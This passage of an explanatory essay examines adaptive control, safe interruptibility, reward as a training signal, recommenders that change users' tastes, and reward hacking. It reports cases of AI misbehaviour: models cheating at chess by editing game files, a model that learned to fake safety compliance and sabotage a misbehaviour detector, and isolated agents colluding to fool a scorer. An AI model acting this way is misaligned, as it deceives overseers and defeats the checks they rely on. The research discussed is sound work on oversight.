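*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, written for NASA by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence. A minute after launch, arcing from the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they didn't consider it critical to the flight. Warning lights came on and the data reaching the ground became erratic, but ground control kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The aircraft was slowly turning off its heading.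 Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the plane in thin air and, the evidence indicates, forgot to disengage the MH-96.

At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

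Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. The controller had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain. They also point to the electrical disturbance that began the accident, and think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions became clear. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasizes failures of electrical power and instruments, and oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine.

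Adaptation mattered because it passed the choice of gain from the pilot to a rule. A fixed gain that was too high could also have set off an oscillation, but somebody would have chosen it. People still had some control over the MH-96. Its engineers could predict the fault in general terms, and the pilot could switch the system off. But he was overworked and short of reliable information, and once the oscillation began he had seconds to realize that he needed to.

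The crash's implications for adaptive control today are less clear. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the systems NASA had flown as experimental or prototype ones whose performance nobody had seriously tried to optimize. Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that one control surface lost 80% of its effect. The simulated MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller recovered. They also say that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a failure they chose themselves. Their simulation reproduced most of the events of the crash, but not the recovery from the spin just before the fatal oscillation.

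### Learning from interruptions

The MH-96 stayed on because the pilot forgot to turn it off. A system that learns from rewards may itself learn to avoid being interrupted, since an interruption changes the rewards it collects.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the trip outdoors, the outside job therefore earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although nobody intended to teach it that.

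They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour instead of a feature of the world. When the operator presses the button, the robot follows a policy the designers chose, such as stopping. Whether this bias disappears depends on how the robot learns.

Two standard methods differ on this point. Both keep a score for each action in each situation and update it using the reward plus a discounted score for the next action. *Q-learning* uses the score of the best action available next, while *Sarsa* uses the score of the action the robot actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

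In one of the paper's examples, a reward counts for half as much with each step of delay. A robot can stay in one room and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.8. Or it can take a route through a second room and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But in the second room, an operator sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. That action is worth at most 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, compared with 2 if he leaves the robot alone. Suppose he steps in half the time. The two methods then score the move into the second room as follows:

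- Q-learning: 1 + ½ × 2 = 2
- Sarsa: at most 1 + ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.75

With Q-learning the robot still prefers the second room, but with Sarsa it stays in the first, where nobody interrupts it. This happens because Sarsa's scores accurately estimate what the robot will earn, interruptions included, and requires no desire to escape. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa removes the problem. After an interruption, the modified method updates its score using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

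In the test for agency by Kenton and colleagues, the mouse learned to work around the tampered floor. A robot using Q-learning doesn't learn to work around its operator in this way, because it leaves out the operator's forced actions when it values a plan. In terms of plasticity, the designers have removed one influence on what the robot learns. The operator can change what the robot does now without changing what it later tries to do. The drawback is that the warehouse robot will keep going out into the rain, and someone will have to keep carrying it back.

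### What safe interruption requires

With Q-learning, the robot is guaranteed in the long run to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. To prove this, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the robot's world has a finite number of situations, that the robot can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation forever. These assumptions rule out irreversible mistakes, so the proof doesn't cover robots that can fall down the stairs and break, which are the sort that most need a stop button.

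The proof requires endless trials, but a robot that the operator always stops at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it. The proof therefore has the robot sometimes ignore the button, less and less often over time. On one schedule the proof allows, the button fails one time in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and one time in a hundred after 10,000 visits. Designers could make the button completely reliable from the start, but they would lose the proof's guarantee about what the robot learns.

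The paper extends a weaker version of the result to an idealized learner that no real computer could run, in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. This shows that even a very capable learner need not resist interruption, but not that every learning method can easily be given this property. The paper leaves open the case of *policy search*, which adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping scores for actions. Many reinforcement learning methods for training language models are of this kind.

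*New paper* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the work on safe interruption a new approach to corrigibility, the wider problem of building systems that don't resist correction. Safe interruption covers only part of that problem, since the operator still has to notice when to interrupt the system.

### Applying the guarantees to a feed

These results differ greatly in what they assume, and a news feed meets some of the assumptions much better than others.

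| Result | What it assumes | Does a news feed qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment | The two exchange signals from finite sets, in discrete steps | Yes, but the environment includes bots as well as makers and users |
| The adaptive controller brings the error to zero | The equation has the right form, the correction pushes the right way, and there is no noise or hidden lag | No, since nobody has such an equation for users |
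| A limit on the gain prevents harmful drift | Engineers know a range of settings that is safe | Only if the makers can find such a range by testing |
| Q-learning isn't biased by interruptions | The reward is correct, every situation stays reachable, and trials never end | No, because users can leave for good and clicks are only a proxy |

A maker can still use the methods without the proofs. She could cap the share of angry posts at 60%, and the cap would hold whatever the users or the bots did. She could also exclude from the training data any clicks made while her staff were overriding the feed, though Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias.

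Their assumption that the reward is correct is the hardest to satisfy. Even a learner that does not resist interruption will go back to pursuing its reward once the interruption ends. If the reward is wrong, the operator will have to keep interrupting it.

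## What a system learns from a reward signal

Samuel thought that a learning machine's apparent intentions all derive from its programmer, who sets the score. Russell expects a machine to pursue whatever objective people give it, however badly they state it. They disagree about the danger, but both seem to assume that the score determines what the machine will try to do. If so, whoever sets the score controls the behaviour.

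A reward is only a number that a training procedure uses to decide which changes to a policy to keep. The same number can lead to quite different behaviour, depending on how the procedure uses it and what the system had already learned.

### What training strengthens

Many systems learn by a method called *policy gradient*. The system takes an action, and the training procedure then changes the policy's parameters, θ, by

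Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(s, a)

Here *r* is the reward, α is a constant that sets the step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. Suppose a robot has one parameter, θ, and puts each can it finds into a bin with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, that probability is 50%. If the robot bins a can and the reward is 1, then with α = 1 the formula raises θ by 0.5, and the probability that it bins the next can rises to 62%. If the reward is 0, θ stays the same. The reward affects only the size of the update. The policy doesn't take it as an input, and nobody needs to calculate it after training.

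In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues from this mechanism that trained systems will mostly not become "reward optimizers". Such systems would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is recognizing trash and picking it up, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes its updates, but Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. A robot that cared about trash might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

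Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

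If he is right, people who choose a reward can predict behaviour less well than they may think. One robot might seek tidy rooms and another might seek button presses. As long as the button stayed out of reach, both would earn the same rewards and look the same to their makers. They would behave differently only when the button came within reach. The makers could then train the second robot further, but they could not have known from the reward they chose at the start which robot they had.

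### Whether a capable system would seek the reward anyway

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a reply to the essay. He wrote that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore trying to do the task, so training will favour it. The two policies would score the same only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Suppose human raters approve 90% of a chatbot's correct answers, but 95% of correct answers that also flatter them. A chatbot that aims for approval would flatter the raters and score higher than one that aims only to be correct, so training would push towards seeking approval.

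Steve Byrnes defended a softer version of Turner's claim, that a trained system won't *necessarily* try to maximize its reward. He pointed out that a system has to encounter a situation where the reward and the task diverge before training can reinforce its behavior there. It may come to value the task first and then avoid such situations. Proofs that a learning method will find the most rewarding policy generally assume that it keeps trying everything. Turner remarks that a person who learned this way would travel across the world to take cocaine. People can predict that a drug would be rewarding and still avoid it, because they already care about other things.

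What a system learns from reward also depends on the training method. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods. Q-learning instead chooses actions by their estimated future reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Turner allows that a system could become a reward optimizer if it was already thinking about reward when the reward arrived, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. His robot starts with no such thoughts, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and tests before anyone uses either to train it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case. His more modest point, that a high score doesn't show that a system is pursuing the score, still seems right for methods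 of every kind.

### When changing the user pays

Designers also choose how far ahead a system counts its rewards. As with the user who wanted football on some days and politics on others, this choice can create or remove an incentive to change someone's tastes, even if the reward stays the same.

Suppose a user clicks 10% of calm posts and 6% of angry ones, but once she has seen ten angry posts, she clicks 14% of them. A feed that shows her *n* calm posts gets 0.10*n* clicks on average. If it shows her only angry posts, and *n* is more than 10, it gets

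10 × 0.06 + (*n* − 10) × 0.14 = 0.14*n* − 0.8

This is the larger number only if *n* is more than 20.

| Posts that count toward the score | Clicks if all are calm | Clicks if all are angry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

Many learning systems have no fixed cut-off and instead give each later reward a little less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ at every step. In this example, the feed loses 4 percentage points on each of the first ten posts and gains 4 on every post after that. It gains overall if the later posts carry more than half of the total weight, which requires γ¹⁰ > ½, or γ above about 0.933. Setting γ at 0.95 rather than 0.9 therefore rewards the feed for changing this user's tastes, though few people choosing between those values would think they were deciding that.

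A short horizon removes the incentive to change the user, but she may change anyway. Suppose the feed credits each post only with its own click and, like the earlier feed with calm and angry posts, picks at random one time in ten. At first it shows about 5 angry posts in every 100, so after 200 posts the user has seen about ten by chance. From then on she clicks 14% of angry posts. After roughly another 200 posts, the running average click rate for angry posts passes 10%, and the feed switches to them. She ends up with the same feed as in the earlier example, although no update rewarded the feed for changing her.

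### Experiments with simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's users or inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Such shifts can be desirable. An effective collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen.

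They call an incentive *hidden* if a system could gain by some behaviour but learns as though it couldn't. They then tested whether a change in the learning method would expose it. In one test, a system plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore gives up reward now for more later, like showing someone angry posts that she doesn't yet click so that she will click them later. Krueger and his co-authors set the system to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected, and under ordinary training it did.

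The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel and the procedure regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 a round, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so the procedure tends to copy cooperators. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

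This toy game is more relevant to the question of control than the later, more lifelike simulations. The rewards and the instruction to ignore the future stayed the same, but the behaviour reversed when the researchers changed how the learners were selected. The makers of a real system choose its training procedure as well as its reward, so they can prevent this. But they might not realize that a routine change meant to speed up training could also make the system take more account of the future.

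Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among several copies of the environment so that the later benefit of one learner's actions goes to another. In the simple tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, though with one combination of settings the systems still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It didn't work in a simulated news service, where each article raised a user's interest in its topic and also affected whether similar users came back. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system can seem harmless because it isn't yet good enough to find the strategy of changing users' interests.

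In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used a Q-learning recommender to get clicks from one of five simulated users over 30 posts. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on research into polarization, they designed the users to become more attached to their own side whenever they saw posts from the other. A strongly left-wing user started out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of everything else.

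With left-wing users, the recommender learned what they liked during roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked but which hardened their views, and in the second half it showed left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did neither with the centrist user, because nothing it showed him would change his tastes. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

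Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the recommender. It also polarized users a little, but only by chance. The recommender therefore gained little from its manipulative strategy, yet it learned that strategy every time they retrained it. A company looking only at the total reward would have had hardly any reason to prefer either policy, and couldn't have seen that one of them worked by changing people.

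The study used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy for a problem like this one. Commercial systems mostly use larger neural-network versions, which might never find the strategy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues directly tested the effect of how far ahead a recommender plans in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. They also asked how engaging the chosen posts would have been to the same users with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

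| Recommender | Engagement, by users' current tastes | By their original tastes | By their tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, by showing posts that its users would on balance have disliked before they started using it. The short-horizon one pushed people less far in the same direction, much like the feed in the example that changed its user by accident. Adding the last two measures to the reward made the shift much smaller. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which left engagement below the short-horizon system's level, and a company that depends on engagement might consider that a substantial loss.

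The prediction results in their paper are encouraging. They trained a model of the users on records of past clicks, without giving it the rules by which tastes changed, and it forecast the shifts under a new recommender fairly well. A company could run such a forecast before releasing a recommender. It would still have to decide which changes are bad, since a penalty for any move away from a user's original tastes would also hold back someone who had simply become interested in politics.

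In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language-model chatbots on approval from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible users.

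All of these users were programs, which the researchers designed so that they could be changed or exploited. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The experiments show that ordinary learning methods can find a strategy for changing or exploiting users where one exists. Field data on feeds would be needed to learn how often such strategies exist for real people.

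### Raising the score and defeating its purpose

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward signal in a way that defeats the signal's purpose. Composer's invalid commands are an example, because they avoided penalties without getting any code written. A system can do this without having reward as its goal, if it has learned some behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. Reward hacking is therefore compatible with Turner's argument.

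Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the average score on it can never lower the average score on what people want. They show that a proxy that measures only part of what people want is usually hackable, even if it measures that part correctly. For instance, a school might want its tutoring program to teach both mathematics and reading but score it only on an accurate mathematics test. A program that raises pupils' results by 5 points in each subject scores 5, and its value to the school is 10. If it drops reading and gains 7 points in mathematics, its score rises to 7 but its value to the school falls to 7.

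Language models began to do this conspicuously once developers trained them at scale to solve problems by trial and error. In early 2025 the research group Palisade had seven models play Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. TIME's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which were among the first trained this way, tried to hack the game without prompting. Slightly older models did so only when the researchers nudged them. In one game o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

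The models were frozen during these games, with no further training, so cheating could not earn them a reward. They carried habits from training into a situation that their makers had not set up. Freezing a model prevents it from learning new habits of this kind but does not remove the ones it already has.

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), from a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. The evidence was the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the cheating, and stating the purpose more clearly might help less than one would hope.

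### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model trained on a faulty reward can learn more than how to exploit that fault, so developers may not be able to treat each case as a separate repair. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real ones. The model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about harmful goals, co-operate with imaginary wrongdoers and pretend to follow safety rules, although the researchers had not trained it to do any of these things. When they asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

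Further training on human ratings only partly worked. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, so anyone who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

Telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat did help. Models given this permission misbehaved least elsewhere, while models strictly warned against cheating misbehaved most. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only a way of doing the task. This is still a theory, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that the reward alone determines what a system learns. The reward for a given action was the same throughout, as in the game that Krueger and colleagues devised, yet a few sentences of instruction changed what the model learned,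 in a direction most people would not have guessed.

The same finding gives developers a new way to redirect a model, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it. Developers can limit the harm from a loophole without closing it, which is useful when they can't find every loophole.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious known case of agents pursuing a high score instead of doing their task. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because they contained mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had contacted one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents involved had been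 given tasks that could not be solved honestly.

The investigators, two of whom work for METR, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them and to fail any agent that had cheated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarized OpenAI's early account, which was that the agents were seeking the answers themselves. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary, lists some less common reasons for joining, such as finding the solution to a particular task or getting shared computing resources.

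OpenAI had apparently never switched on the check that worried the agents. They had inferred the rule from a published paper about the exercises, and went to great lengths to get round it. Once a system can reason about how people will score it, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the score, and the people who set the real score may not know those beliefs. For the robot with one parameter, by contrast, the reward mattered only through the updates it caused.

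The incident is mixed evidence for the view that Turner was wrong and these agents sought reward above all. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is odd behaviour for a system that seeks only its own score. Several of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves, however, so they may have seen little to lose. Their aim seems to have been to get exercises of this kind marked as passed, by any agent and any means. That is close to what training would have rewarded, but not identical to it, and it is not what OpenAI wanted.

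Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, but the records were so long that the team had to use AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of them. The team didn't investigate how training had produced these motives. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked companies to let independent researchers investigate that question in the most serious incidents.

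### Whether developers can engineer cheating away

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its measurements of how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

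All these companies train their models with rewards, so training with rewards can't make a high rate of cheating unavoidable. A high rate doesn't simply come with ability either. The US standards agency NIST describes an earlier study in which researchers built impossible versions of common tests to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently do something differently that reduces cheating, at least in those scenarios.

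Other tests give higher figures for the same companies. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it was still the lowest rate on CheatBench. The next lowest was 39%, while Gemini reached 75% and Grok 78%. The companies' ranking therefore seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

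UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models for cheating on hacking exercises with clear rules, without prompting them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The model with the highest rate was run 475 times. These models were older than those on Gray Swan's list, so the companies may have improved since, or the exercises may have been more likely to elicit cheating. The institute used an AI monitor to detect cheating and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.

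If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, updates will favour undetected cheating as much as honest work. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that developers might inadvertently be training models to hide their cheating. The rate of detected cheating could then fall because models cheat less or because they hide it better, and no one could tell which from the rate alone.

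Even if an agent rarely cheats, the chance that it cheats at least once grows with the number of tasks. If it cheats on 0.8% of tasks independently, the chance that it cheats at least once in 200 tasks is 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. Everyday tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios written to measure cheating, so the real figure may be much lower. But one cheat can matter more than the other 199 tasks combined, and a customer who needs every task done honestly would still have to check the work.

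The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% is good evidence that developers can reduce reward hacking, but much weaker evidence that they can eliminate it, because a proxy is rarely unhackable. Developers can close a loophole once they know of it, as Cursor did when it began counting invalid commands as failures. But the repaired reward is still a proxy, and the next round of training will search it for loopholes just as thoroughly.

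## Evidence from recommendation and pricing systems in use

Recommendation and pricing systems in use give some evidence of how learning affects users and customers, but the evidence is hard to interpret because these systems differ from simpler ones in several ways at once. A news feed learns, but it also reaches millions of people, and its owner wants them to keep scrolling. If the same owner applied a fixed rule to the same people, it might do just as much harm.

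The best test would compare a learning system with a frozen copy that had the same owner, goal and users. Published studies mostly make other comparisons, so the evidence they provide about learning depends on what else differed between their groups.

### A bedtime campaign that backfired

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, tried to get people to go to bed by showing them clips of under thirty seconds in which 28 celebrities said it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that people who were more likely to receive the clips used the app more at night, and continued to for weeks after the campaign ended.

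The platform ranks videos by a score that depends on the user's record, the video's features and the context, including the time of day. It randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group and left the rest with the ordinary ranking. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminder clips' scores for the treatment group. The bonus stopped for a user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group.

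In the treatment group, 18.5% of people saw a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% in the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many people who never saw a clip. If the campaign affected only those who saw one because of the bonus, the effect on them was about six times as large, and their late-night use nearly doubled.

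Late-night use remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks before the increase faded, but those weekly estimates are borderline, at only about twice their standard errors. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use may have fallen slightly, as the platform intended.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what the recommender learned. If a system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows her any, so it collects little evidence of its mistake. They also assume that the platform doesn't change its policy for every small correction. Suppose the right share of such videos for her is 60%, the system's estimate is 20%, and the platform changes its policy only if the estimate moves by more than 10 points. An ordinary week's data might close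 a tenth of the gap, or 4 points, which is too little to change the policy. A week in which she responds to a celebrity clip might close half the gap, raising the estimate to 40%. Her feed then changes and stays changed after the campaign. On this account, the campaign served the same purpose as the random trials that designers build into learning systems.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had instead worked as advertisements, by making people keener on celebrities or on the app. The treatment group watched no more live broadcasts than the control group did. These broadcasts are on the same app but outside the short-video recommender. The researchers then separated the number of videos people were shown in each category from the proportion they chose to watch. Recommendations shifted most toward categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment.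 The proportion watched rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities, whereas an advertisement for celebrities should have raised it most for videos like theirs.

These tests make persuasion a less likely explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of learning, because everyone in the experiment had a recommender that kept learning. A new habit of staying up could explain why late-night use rose most and stayed high longest. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of shifting recommendations across 38 categories. But since the platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, even a recommender that had stopped learning might show a different mix to people who had started watching at 3 a.m.

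Two other details support the learning account only weakly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9%, while the share going to celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%. The researchers expected the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. They report that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

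The experiment clearly shows that being able to stop an action doesn't mean being able to undo its effects. People kept staying up after the platform ended the campaign on schedule. If the recommender's learning was the cause, the platform could have excluded that week's data from training, but only if somebody had suspected the problem. The recommender's goal also mattered, because a system scored on how much its users slept could have learned from the same responses not to show them celebrities late at night.

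### Ranked and chronological feeds

A chronological feed is a fixed tool because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, whatever she clicks. Comparing it with a ranked feed is one way to compare the effects of fixed and adaptive systems on people.

Ranked feeds hold attention better than chronological ones. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper about feeds that users can direct themselves, recounts that a group Twitter kept on a chronological feed received about 38% fewer posts a day as of November 2021. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Researchers working with Meta during that year's US election switched people from ranked to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

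That study tested only what happens when someone turns the ranking off, so its result may not mean that ranking has little effect on opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested turning it on as well as off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had used the ranked feed before the study, and 4,965 completed it.

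People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and moved to the right on several current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the other way moved by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward each party.

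Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, 11.7% of the switchers followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from whichever accounts a user follows, so it would keep showing posts from newly followed accounts after the user turned the ranking off. The researchers estimate that the switchers' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they otherwise would have. A fixed rule can therefore preserve an effect that an adaptive system produced, even after that system is removed.

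Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence than the rest. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

The experiment also does not show that learning caused the change in opinions. X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts that people don't follow and shows 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Its average post had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A fixed formula that favoured posts with many likes might have changed opinions in much the same way, and a learning system with a different objective might not have changed them at all. The researchers say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

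Experiments of this size also can't show what would happen if a whole platform switched. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to a chronological feed for all users. In the model, engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rises in about a third of the months. The effects of a fixed feed still depend on what people are posting, even though the feed itself is easy to describe.

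### Pinterest's longer horizon

Most companies decide what their ranking systems should reward without considering whether to give up ranking. Some now reward more than the next click. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), staff at Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, describe how they trained its recommenders to keep people coming back.

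Whether someone returns next month is a poor reward signal, because it arrives late and could be due to any of hundreds of recommendations. The team therefore looked for earlier signs. Among people who had been active on no more than one day in each of two weeks, they examined what those who then became regular users had done on the day in between. After the team adjusted for how many pictures each person had seen and for their usual behaviour, people who clicked a lot were less likely to return, although they had seemed more likely to before the adjustment. Saving pictures and exploring related ones remained good signs, so the team used those actions as rewards.

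They also penalised pictures that people opened and then closed within a second. In the first live test, the overall figures for the home feed improved. Only after measuring for longer did the team see that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Half a second worked better as the threshold for these users. After the team set separate thresholds and retuned the weights, successful sessions (visits in which someone saved, searched or took a similar action) rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, with no sign of harm to the less active group.

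Here the makers failed to predict an effect but corrected it without having to understand the policy the recommender had learned. They needed to measure for long enough and to look at less active users separately. Wang and colleagues report that new software has cut the time it takes to turn an idea for a reward into an experiment from about three weeks to two days. Experiments on the home feed still take three or four weeks, so checking the effects now takes much longer than changing the reward.

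Both groups in each Pinterest test had a system that learns. The tests therefore measure the effect of changing the reward, which was small, and can't show whether a fixed recommender would have been easier to control.

### Finding tastes and changing them

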